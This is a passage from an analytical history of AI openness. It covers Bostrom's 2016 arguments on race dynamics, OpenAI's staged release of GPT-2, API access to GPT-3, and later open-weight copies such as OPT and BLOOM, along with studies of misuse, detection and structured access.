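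He thought the first of these mattered least, because a little more openness would change the overall speed of progress only modestly. Faster progress would leave less time for safety work, which openness would speed up less because it was likely to be fairly open anyway. But it would also bring the benefits sooner to people now alive, almost 1% of whom die each year, and a safe superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic.

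Bostrom gave much more weight to how close the race would be. Developers differ in ability partly because each has ideas and code that the others lack. If everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, that difference disappears, and more developers will be near the frontier when the decisive system is within reach.

This matters because some safety work may be possible only at the end of development. Bostrom supposed that a developer has a fully functional AI but needs six more months to design, install and test a way of controlling it. A developer two years ahead can take the six months, but one only three months ahead would lose its lead to someone less careful, and perhaps its influence over what happens next. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the leader, so a leader that stopped for six months would fall behind them if everyone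 else kept going. Closed rivals would probably pass it sooner.

A close race also makes it harder to use safety measures that weaken the AI. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a developer with a large lead, unlike one with no lead, can accept the handicap for a while and use the time to persuade other countries not to launch the unsafe version.

The number of competitors matters as well as their distance from the leader. Bostrom expected that a large enough pool would include at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. To put rough numbers on this, suppose each of n teams independently has a 10% chance of being that reckless. The probability that at least one is reckless is

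1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which comes to 27% for three teams, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. Real teams influence each other, so their choices aren't independent, but the probability still rises quickly even if most teams are careful.

A later forum post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, applied the same reasoning to OpenAI itself. It argued that the danger DeepMind posed grew once it had a credible competitor, and that OpenAI made it easier for others to compete too by sharing its results. The weakness in this argument is that rivals might have appeared anyway, in which case OpenAI would have changed who was racing more than how close the race was.

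### Computing power and small teams

Bostrom wrote that if all developers have the same algorithms, the main remaining differences between them are computing power and data. He thought this would tend to favour those who were already rich and powerful, since computers can be bought and governments can control them fairly easily. A breakthrough in algorithms, by contrast, could come from a small group that nobody expected. He thought a single company or small group was more likely to make a critical discovery than to control most of the world's computing power. Openness might therefore appeal to someone who would rather see existing governments and the general public in charge than whichever laboratory got lucky.

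The effect goes the other way if computing power is plentiful and the only thing missing is an idea. Bostrom showed this in a footnote with a simple model. Building an AI takes k key ideas, and each one occurs to researchers at a rate of r per researcher per year. The chance that a lone researcher has a particular idea within y years is

p = 1 − e^(−ry),

and the chance of having all k is p^k. For a team of n researchers who share everything internally, the chance of having a particular idea rises to

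q = 1 − e^(−rny),

so the team is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed. With r = 0.1, one year of work and a team of ten, the results are:

| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher succeeds | Team of ten succeeds | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 times |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | 293 times |

In Bostrom's model, if every project is closed, each has to find all the ideas itself, which puts a large team far ahead of a small one. If other people have published all the ideas but one, ten researchers are only 6.6 times as likely as one researcher to find the last, so openness would help a small group to win. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and he didn't know whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck, so he reached no conclusion about the overall effect of openness on existing powers.

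### Less monopoly and more scrutiny

Bostrom agreed with Musk that a closer race would make it less likely that one developer monopolised the benefits of AI. He noted that people who care mainly about those alive today have a fairly good reason to want this, because the resources of a future civilisation might be so vast that going from no share to a small one would matter far more to a person than going from a small share to a large one.

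Bostrom was much less convinced that many AIs would keep each other in check. He observed that many competing modern humans once shared the planet with other human species, and that this competition did little to protect those species. AIs built from the same published code might also share a flaw and all fail together. If a variety of AIs did help, a single developer could create them and make sure they were evenly matched.

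He also saw dangers in power staying divided. Some future technology may favour attack over defence. An engineered microbe, for example, might be cheap to make and very expensive to guard against. The more independent groups have access to such a technology, the more likely one is to use it, by accident or on purpose. If fewer groups had advanced AI, they might find it easier to agree on how to prevent this.

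For the control problem, the strongest argument for openness was outside scrutiny. Openness lets outsiders make a system more capable as well as safer, but Bostrom gave two reasons why safety might gain more. Developers get constant feedback on whether their system works and much less on whether it is safe, which makes it easier to fool themselves about safety. And since everyone benefits from safety, outsiders may be more willing than the developer to work on it. If a developer is unusually careful, however, outsiders might be less conscientious than its own staff. Bostrom added that most groups would probably consider themselves unusually careful.

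Bostrom concluded that developers should be open about safety techniques, as long as this didn't reveal too much else, and generally open about their goals and how they are run. He thought openness about code and science was good in the near term but looked harmful close to superintelligence. He called these conclusions tentative, and they are recommendations rather than forecasts.

### Private reasons to publish

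Bostrom discussed why a company might share its work for its own benefit while considering whether companies would still invest in research if openness cut into their profits. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter see temporary monopolies as the reward for innovation, and a rule that forced developers to publish might reduce that reward.

Bostrom listed several incentives to innovate that would remain under openness. Research keeps a company skilled enough to understand and use others' discoveries. Copying takes time, so an inventor can profit before others catch up. A company may also own a complementary asset, something the new idea makes more valuable. A mining company with hard-to-reach ore, for example, profits from a better mining technique even if competitors copy it. A software firm can give its program away and earn money from the consulting and technical support that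 users need. In a footnote, Bostrom mentioned Android, a free operating system usually bundled with proprietary software, and noted that large companies often use open-source projects to share development costs.

Companies also have a self-interested reason to avoid secrecy, because openness helps them hire. Researchers want to publish to build their reputations, and the most talented young ones have the most to gain from showing what they can do. Bostrom added that a project could use openness to measure its work against outside standards and to win prestige.

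Bostrom then set these benefits aside, explaining that he was asking whether openness was desirable for the world, not whether it gave particular groups a tactical advantage. That is a legitimate choice, but it meant that he explained why companies might give software away, and why it would be dangerous for many developers to be close to the frontier, without asking whether companies would create that danger for profit.

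When Bostrom considered one laboratory choosing to be more open than others, his example was a laboratory that gave up money for altruistic reasons. He thought this would probably speed up research, at least where the work was theoretical or improved methods rather than creating a product that competed directly with commercial ones. An open-weight model often does compete directly with commercial products. Its developer also may not be giving up money, if it earns more from cloud services or advertising or if its model was too far behind to sell well.

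### Starting open and closing later

Bostrom reasoned that openness in the early years might do little harm, because whatever a laboratory publishes long before the critical stage will probably have spread by then anyway. A project could therefore start open, gain the near-term benefits, and close as advanced AI approached. Sutskever had described almost the same plan in his email.

Bostrom also saw a drawback to the plan. Openness can reassure competitors, who have less reason to put speed before safety if they believe they will share in the benefits even when they lose. But a laboratory that reserves the right to close can do so exactly when sharing matters most. Its competitors know this, so its early openness is not what Bostrom calls a credible commitment and gives them no reason to slow down.

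Bostrom mentioned in a footnote that it might be better for a laboratory to start closed and open up later. If going from closed to open is easier than the reverse, a laboratory that starts open gives up a valuable option. This condition holds for weights, because a laboratory can't undo a release. But releasing one model doesn't assure competitors that the laboratory will release the next.

### How Bostrom's conditionals have held up

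Bostrom didn't forecast that laboratories would keep their best models closed, or that nobody would publish a model close to the frontier. Most of his testable statements are about what would follow if developers were more open. Those statements have been only partly tested, because the leading developers have become less open instead.

Bostrom expected openness to narrow leads. Consistent with this, followers have released many models, and the gap between open-weight and closed models is short. But it is hard to say how much openness contributed. The followers that publish had to build capable models first, and they would have been about as close to the leader if they had kept those models private. Publishing the weights mostly helps other developers, including weaker ones that can now start from a strong model. Openness may therefore have increased the number of developers close behind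 the leader without reducing the leader's advantage.

Bostrom's claim that computing power would become the main difference between developers looks better. Companies with access to the same papers and weights still differ enormously in what they can spend on training. But leading laboratories also have methods they don't publish, so computing power became important without the full openness his claim assumed. He described computing power as fairly widely distributed, which is true of computers in general but not of the very large clusters needed for frontier training. With open weights, the claim also applies much more to building the next frontier model than to using the last one, because the developer has already paid to train that one.

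Nobody can yet test the argument about six months of safety work, because it concerns the final stage before superintelligence. It also depends less than the other arguments on whether developers publish code, weights or nothing. It depends mostly on how far the nearest careless competitor is behind the leader, and a competitor can catch up in secret.

The paper is a limited guide to the following years because it omits two things. It does not discuss weights, which is understandable for 2016. It also does not consider that a company trailing the leaders might publish its work. This is harder to excuse, because Bostrom had already listed the reasons for such a company to publish, and OpenAI was acting on one of them while he wrote, using its openness to recruit researchers.

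## 2018 to 2020: withholding GPT-2 and selling access to GPT-3

In April 2018 OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a short statement of principles, that it still published most of its research, but that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Sutskever had told Musk in private two years earlier that OpenAI would share less. OpenAI also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

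This forecast was bold for its time, because AI researchers then usually released their trained models. It is also an early statement of the motive claim, since safety and security were the only reasons OpenAI gave for publishing less. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources" but didn't say that the need for money might also make it more secretive.

### Reasons to publish less

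*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), published two months before the Charter, examined how criminals, governments and others might misuse AI. Its 26 authors came from OpenAI, the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and several other organisations. Its main recommendations were general. Howard (2019) lists all four in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, including taking possible misuse into account when choosing what to research and borrowing good practice from fields such as computer security.

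Brundage and colleagues also suggested more specific publication measures for further study. Researchers in sensitive areas could assess the risks of a paper before publishing it, or share some results only with organisations they trusted. A company could also offer a system only as a service, as some already did with image recognition, so that it could limit how fast anyone used the system and forbid malicious uses in its terms. OpenAI released GPT-3 in much this way two years later. Some risk writers had therefore noticed early on that a company could reduce misuse and make money with the same arrangement.

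The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, went further in November 2018, when Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 update: our new research directions* that it would keep most of its results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI studied the theory of how to make a powerful AI do what its designers intend, and Soares feared that a good theory might also help people build more capable AI.

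Soares explained the worry with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding error in a calculation, which makes the answer more trustworthy but never makes the computer faster. He thought MIRI should publish its insights widely if they were like that. Probability theory doesn't recognise pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning that does. Soares thought it very hard to know beforehand which example a new insight would resemble.

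He also had practical reasons. MIRI's researchers reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats, and writing up half-finished ideas took time. He expected the policy to make it harder to hire people, raise money and get useful criticism, and he said these drawbacks were why MIRI hadn't adopted it years earlier. MIRI had no product to protect, so its policy is this period's clearest case of closure without a commercial motive. It is weak evidence about weights, though, because MIRI had no large models to release or withhold.

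### Four versions of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI estimated that about half of the model's samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

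OpenAI published a research paper on GPT-2, a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size, and code for generating text. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse and spam in bulk. It quoted the Charter's forecast and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early example of it.

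OpenAI wasn't sure that withholding the weights was the right decision and called it an experiment. It conceded that some other researchers could reproduce and publish the model. But it argued that withholding the weights would reduce the number who could do so at first and give people more time to discuss the consequences.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It would publish progressively larger versions and look for harm after each one, while selected partners studied the versions it hadn't yet published. The stages were:

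| Date | Parameters | Increase over previous version | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | – | – |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 2.9 times | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 2.2 times | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 2.0 times | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a Cornell University survey described below. OpenAI originally gave the first three model sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected them.

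Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others were likely to publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version, so releasing it would add little risk. Rivals' capabilities thus influenced OpenAI's decisions from the start. Staged release gave OpenAI only limited control, since it could cancel a later release but couldn't take back an earlier one.

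### The evidence between stages

OpenAI and its partners looked for actual misuse of GPT-2, tested whether readers believed its text, and tried to build software that could detect that text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) reported the results.

OpenAI divided possible attackers into people with few skills or resources, people able to build something like a spam tool, and highly skilled groups such as those that work for governments. It looked for misuse by monitoring public online forums. By November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. Monitoring forums is a reasonable way to find amateurs, but it is unlikely to detect groups that work for governments.

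Terrorism researchers at one partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, tested what an attacker could do with GPT-2. They fine-tuned versions of it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and produced synthetic propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could use the model, but it did not show that any had done so.

The Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested how believable GPT-2's text was. In one early experiment, 72% of one group of readers found its articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI explained in August that a person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the result applies to a person working with the model rather than to the model running alone.

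Before OpenAI decided whether to publish the full GPT-2 model, Cornell researchers showed text from three sizes of the model to about 200 people per size. The average credibility score rose by 0.65 points between the 355-million and 774-million versions, but by only 0.19 between the 774-million version and the full model. OpenAI said the small second increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. This reasoning is sensible for a single decision, but a developer could use it to justify a series of small steps that add up to a large one. The survey also measured only how believable the text was, while OpenAI had originally worried about how cheaply someone could produce thousands of such texts.

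GPT-2's output was harder to detect than OpenAI would have liked. Solaiman and colleagues began with a simple classifier based on the frequency of words and word pairs. On unrestricted samples, it correctly distinguished human from synthetic text 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI also fine-tuned another language model as a detector, which reached about 95% accuracy on the full GPT-2.

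In August OpenAI had estimated that a practical detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are synthetic, and its detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 synthetic posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts are synthetic. At 99.9% accuracy, it catches 9,990 synthetic posts and flags 990 human ones, so 91% of the flagged posts are synthetic.

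OpenAI published the detector in November along with the full model, though it recognised that attackers could use it to practise evading detection. The evidence on actual misuse supported release, despite reasons for caution in the evidence on detection and fine-tuning. OpenAI also wanted to complete the plan as an example for later developers. By then other groups had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 would have achieved less than it had in February.

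### Who copied it

In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had publicly released a full-size model. Two master's students at Brown University soon trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version and put the weights online, before OpenAI published the full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate, an assumption they wanted to disprove.

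Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model the same size as GPT-2 and planned to release it, but decided against it after discussing the matter with OpenAI and others. In *Addendum*, a note to his explanation, he reported that his model performed significantly worse than the original, so he may not have been withholding much.

OpenAI announced the closed model in February, and the Brown students released their version about six months later, so OpenAI's policy delayed public access to a model of GPT-2's size by about that long rather than the full nine months. It is hard to say whether that is a long delay. It gave OpenAI's partners time to run their surveys, but not enough time for anyone to solve the detection problem.

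### The argument over staged release

The main argument for the policy was that it gave people time to prepare. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, later said that OpenAI had wanted time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to large language models. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thought people would take a threat seriously only after seeing it demonstrated. By describing GPT-2 before releasing it, OpenAI gave them a warning and a few months to prepare. He compared this with computer security, where someone who finds a flaw is expected to help people prepare before publishing the details.

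Many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Howard reported that specialists in language processing mostly saw nothing new in a larger version of an existing model, and suspected OpenAI of calling it dangerous to attract attention. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and the chip company Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared. By November OpenAI hadn't found any misuse, which partly supported the critics. But the Cornell and Middlebury studies gave the concern some basis by showing that readers believed the model's text and that extremists could adapt it.

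Howard also estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2. The model was about ten times the size of its predecessor, which OpenAI had trained in a month on eight graphics processors, so eighty processors might train GPT-2 in the same time. Renting them would cost about $50,000, which he doubled to about $100,000 to allow for mistakes. A government planning to influence an election could easily afford that, but a small charity or university group trying to defend against such a campaign might not be able to. Withholding the weights might therefore hold back defenders more than the most dangerous attackers. Howard still didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model, because releasing it would bring malicious use sooner.

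The remaining objection was that secrecy would harm research. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) explained that machine-learning researchers expected each other to share advances so that others could check and build on them. Hugh Zhang complained in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that OpenAI had ended its "love affair with open source". A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, rejected comparisons with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. It said AI research could continue to progress only if researchers considered how others might misuse their models.

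Richard Socher, the chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, made two arguments for openness that depend on opposite assessments of the risk, though either might be right. He first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought the models weren't dangerous. Later in 2019, when his team published a language model called CTRL in full, he said that such models were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them to develop defences.

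### When publication helps attackers more

Both sides borrowed their reasoning from computer security. OpenAI called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", security researchers' term for the practice Howard described. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether this was a good comparison in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

Shevlane and Dafoe compared what publication adds for attackers with what it adds for defenders. Publishing does little for attackers who would have got the knowledge anyway, or who can't use it. It most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific idea helps skilled groups that couldn't quite have come up with it themselves, code helps less skilled groups, and weights particularly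 help people who can't afford to train the model.

For defenders, it also matters whether a good defence exists, how many people will work on it once they know about the problem, and how expensive it is to deploy. With software flaws, all of these factors favour defenders. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Software flaws are also so plentiful that attackers would probably find many of them anyway.

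Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted this with a case from 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete defence was to replace the locks in every affected building with ones that had no master key. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because a uranium centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

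They thought AI misuse was often more like the locks than the software. Criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. A phone company might be able to detect fake voices, but it might have to monitor ordinary calls and would flag some innocent ones. Large companies such as Facebook, which would do much of the defending, also had enough researchers to discover many of the relevant ideas without published papers.

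Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They left out all benefits of publication unrelated to security, including scientific progress and outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are doing, so they didn't conclude that researchers should generally publish less.

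They also deliberately left out the possibility that another group would soon publish the same thing, because every researcher could use that argument to excuse publishing. They thought researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

This is a good way to design a norm, but it doesn't reliably predict what happens when only some developers follow it. If a rival will publish an equally good model next month, withholding one now delays public access by only a month, however desirable it would be for every developer to withhold. To predict whether dangerous models would become public, a reader still needed to ask what rivals would gain by publishing them.

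### GPT-3 and the motive claim

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI didn't publish the weights of the full model. On 11 June it announced a service that gave approved customers access to the model. The service began as a private test, and OpenAI introduced prices later that year.

In the announcement, OpenAI gave three reasons for offering a service instead of publishing the models. First, selling access would help pay for its research, including its work on safety and policy. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used the weights, whereas small businesses could use the service. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse, and it said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or deliberate deception.

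Money now came first, although the Charter hadn't given it as a reason to publish less. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for developing its models. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in return for a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its investment.

GPT-2 is a better test of the motive claim than GPT-3. OpenAI was not selling access to GPT-2, and it released the full model after nine months, having found no serious misuse. That fits a concern about safety much better than an attempt to protect a product. OpenAI may also have wanted attention or new staff, and it ended the February announcement by saying it was hiring, but it could have had both by publishing the model.

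Safety and profit both favoured selling access to GPT-3 over publishing the model, because OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it and charge the rest. In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which gave it rights to the underlying model that ordinary customers didn't have. This was plainly a commercial deal, though licensing a model to one large partner is also much less risky than publishing it.

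Later events favour the commercial explanation. After other groups published models of similar size in 2022, withholding GPT-3's weights did much less to prevent misuse, but OpenAI still kept them private. Habit, legal caution or worries about setting a precedent could also explain this. The claim that OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights for safety was therefore at best half right, and OpenAI's own announcement is enough to show that safety wasn't the only important reason.

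### Staged release as advice and as a prediction

In August 2019 OpenAI predicted that staged release, combined with sharing models privately with partners, was "likely to be a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". By then several other developers were also holding back language models. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover, a model that wrote fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it, and at first gave the larger versions only to researchers who asked. Hugging Face, then a young language-software company, decided not to release a large conversational model based on GPT-2. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator.

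The agreement was fairly shallow. The Grover team published its larger weights several months later, using much the same arguments as OpenAI's critics. The Brown students and Salesforce didn't accept the norm at all. Salesforce matters more to the follower claim because it was a large company that deliberately published a model comparable in size to GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full version. Language models were cheap enough in 2019 that a company could do this as ordinary research, without much of a business reason. Still, the release gave risk writers an early example of a well-funded follower ignoring the leader's caution.

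After GPT-2, OpenAI published no more language-model weights until August 2025 and sold access to its models instead. This matched the prediction in the Charter that OpenAI would publish less. Staged release mostly did not become the foundation of responsible release that OpenAI had predicted, at least for frontier weights, though developers kept giving a few testers access before everyone else.

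Staged release works only if the developer keeps the weights secure between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* records that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Staged release also requires somebody to look hard for problems during the delay. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommended that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because testers chosen by the developer might keep quiet about embarrassing results for fear of losing that access.

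The full publication of GPT-2 showed that a model of that ability could become public without obvious disaster, and that OpenAI was willing to act on evidence that the danger was smaller than it had feared. People often cite it as proof that the original warning was foolish, but it doesn't show that the delay was useless, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. It is also weak evidence about stronger models, because GPT-2 needed several attempts to produce a good page of text and a spammer could do well enough without it.

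GPT-3 was much more capable than GPT-2, and copying it required far more computing power than two master's students could easily get. Leahy was one of the people who tried. In July 2020, about a year after deciding to withhold his copy of GPT-2, he helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to build a public version of GPT-3.

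## 2020 to 2022: public copies of GPT-3 and the last forecasts before Llama

EleutherAI never built a model as large as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. It released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in June 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. Anyone could download both models and use them commercially. GPT-J did about as well as a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had described a year earlier. GPT-NeoX-20B did better than that version but worse than the full GPT-3.

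The volunteers published weights so that academics and independent researchers could study large models. They also wanted to speed up research on AI safety, and safety was one of the reasons OpenAI had given for withholding weights. CoreWeave, a new cloud-computing company, provided the computing power for GPT-NeoX-20B for free because it wanted to test its machines and learn what customers would need to train large models.

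EleutherAI was not a well-funded developer, so its releases don't count against the follower claim. Meta's release in May 2022 is a better test.

### Meta's copy and the models that followed

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) describes a family of models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, that Meta's researchers built to match GPT-3. Meta let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters. It offered the largest, OPT-175B, on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a licence that prohibited commercial use.

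Zhang and colleagues at Meta argued that outsiders could not properly study models they could reach only through a paid service, which slowed work on problems such as bias and toxic text. They said sharing one large model would also save other groups from training their own. They put the carbon emissions from training OPT-175B at 75 tonnes, against an estimated 500 tonnes for GPT-3. They also cited safety as a reason to limit who received the weights, so that researchers could measure the model's faults before companies built products on it.

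Meta's caution was limited. OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did, and Zhang and colleagues left out the known remedies because they mainly wanted to reproduce GPT-3. On 16 language tasks tested without worked examples, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten, did worse on three, and gave results too erratic to interpret on the other three. By then GPT-3 was no longer the best closed model. A month earlier Google had announced PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that generally performed better, and had kept its weights private.

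In July 2022 BigScience, an international research project coordinated by Hugging Face, released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. The project trained it on a French public supercomputer with a grant worth about €3 million. Anyone could download BLOOM under a licence that prohibited certain harmful uses. The project complained that only a few industrial laboratories could fully use large language models, and it wanted to change that.

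Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up Zhipu followed in August with GLM-130B, a 130-billion-parameter English and Chinese model. They wanted to give the public a model at least as good as GPT-3 and to show how to train one. Ben Cottier, who studied these releases for Rethink Priorities, thought GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3. He wrote in one place that anyone could download it and in another that users needed approval.

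The release closest to the frontier in 2022 was Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights on 22 August, just over four months after OpenAI announced its closed image generator, DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion had only about a billion parameters, so people could run it on a good home computer. Stability AI said it wanted to make the technology available to everyone, and it also sold access through its website.

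| Model | Released | Parameters | Who could get the weights | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone | About 1 year behind a small GPT-3 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone | Did not match the full GPT-3 |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | Approved researchers | 23 months behind GPT-3, if it matched it |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone, with limits on use | About 2 years behind GPT-3 |
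| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 billion | Researchers, possibly with approval | About 2 years behind GPT-3 |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | About 1 billion | Anyone, with limits on use | About 4 months behind DALL-E 2 |

By the end of 2022, there was some evidence against the follower claim for language models, but it hadn't clearly failed. Meta was well-funded, but two years is a long gap in this field, and Meta chose who got its largest model. For image generators, the claim had failed if Stability AI, which raised about $100 million two months after the release, counts as well-funded. Most writers on catastrophic risk paid more attention to language models, which looked more likely to lead to general-purpose AI.

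### How GPT-3 spread

Cottier's study, which Rethink Priorities published in December 2022, is the most detailed account of how GPT-3's capabilities spread after OpenAI kept the weights private. He spent about 500 hours examining nine language models and interviewing or writing to about 30 experts. He warned that many of his estimates were highly uncertain.

Cottier found that DeepMind had a better model within seven months of GPT-3's publication, but outsiders waited 23 months for the weights of a model about as good as GPT-3, OPT-175B. He counted a model as equally good if its scores were no more than 2% worse, and OPT-175B only just qualified, at about 2% worse on average. When readers objected that people who used OPT-175B found it much worse than GPT-3, he agreed that he would probably no longer call it a successful copy. The true delay may therefore have been a few months longer.

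In those two years, other companies built at least nine models of GPT-3's class and published none of their weights. The models came from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft with Nvidia, AI21 Labs in Israel, Naver in South Korea, and Inspur and Baidu in China. Withholding GPT-3's weights had evidently not stopped well-funded rivals from reaching its level.

Cottier thought Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power they needed, but didn't know a much larger language model would be so useful until OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper and let people try the model. His best guess was that GPT-3 sped up their work by six months. Some cautious researchers concluded that publishing the paper had been more dangerous than publishing the weights would have been.

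Everyone else was held back mainly by the cost of computing and then by a shortage of people who knew how to train large models. Cottier estimated these computing costs:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost of the final training run fell by a factor of seven in 23 months, halving about every eight months. Much of the drop came from better chips. Meta also used other groups' published work, including training code from Nvidia and part of a dataset that EleutherAI had assembled. DeepMind published a better way to balance a model's size against the amount of training text, and Cottier estimated that using it would have cut the cost of matching GPT-3 by another factor of three. Reaching a fixed level of capability was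 quickly getting cheaper while the frontier became more expensive, so many more companies could afford to release a model with older capabilities than could compete for the lead.

Running a finished model cost far less than training one. Cottier calculated that somebody with BLOOM's weights could generate 150 million English words in a day for about $240 of computing, compared with about $4,000 through OpenAI's service. Setup would take a skilled graduate about three months. With about $160,000 of computing, a small team could produce as much text in a year as 1% of everything posted on Twitter. OpenAI had worried about this kind of bulk production when it withheld GPT-2, and after the 2022 releases the company could no longer prevent it by cutting off a customer.

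Cottier thought the leading labs, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, gained almost nothing from the released weights, because the models were two years old and the labs had already built better ones. This supports the view that a release can spread a capability without helping others advance the frontier, at least when it lags far behind the leading models.

### Structured access

In January 2022 Shevlane (2022) proposed "structured access" as an alternative to both secrecy and publication. The developer keeps the AI system and lets people use it, usually over the internet. The developer has to restrict what users can do and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying the system. Someone who holds the weights can modify the model freely, so Shevlane preferred services that run on the developer's computers.

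Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, had earlier worked with Allan Dafoe on the question of when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. The debate over publication treated research as information that a developer either publishes or doesn't. Shevlane now pointed out that a model is also a tool, which people can use without owning. A biologist, for example, can benefit from a model's answers without being able to remove its safeguards.

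Shevlane thought the paid service for GPT-3 was a good early example of structured access but wanted developers to go further. He hoped a better service would prevent misuse and let outside researchers study a model's safety, which is hard for ordinary customers because they see only its answers. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, his summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, presented structured access as a way out of the dilemma laboratories face over how to share a powerful model.

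Shevlane recommended structured access. He called it an "emerging paradigm", which implies that he saw developers moving towards it, but he gave no date or probability for when they would close their models. He was right about the direction at the time. Cottier found that no developer of a GPT-3-class model had given outsiders the weights before OPT-175B appeared in May 2022, and that AI21 Labs and Inspur had copied OpenAI's method of offering access.

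Structured access is weakest when rival developers disagree with it. A developer can monitor its own customers, but a customer it rejects can switch to a similar model that someone else has published. Structured access therefore protects only the capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have. When Shevlane wrote, that meant everything GPT-3 could do that GPT-J couldn't. If open-weight models catch up sooner, structured access still has some value because it gives defenders the newest models first, but that benefit lasts only until a comparable open-weight model is released.

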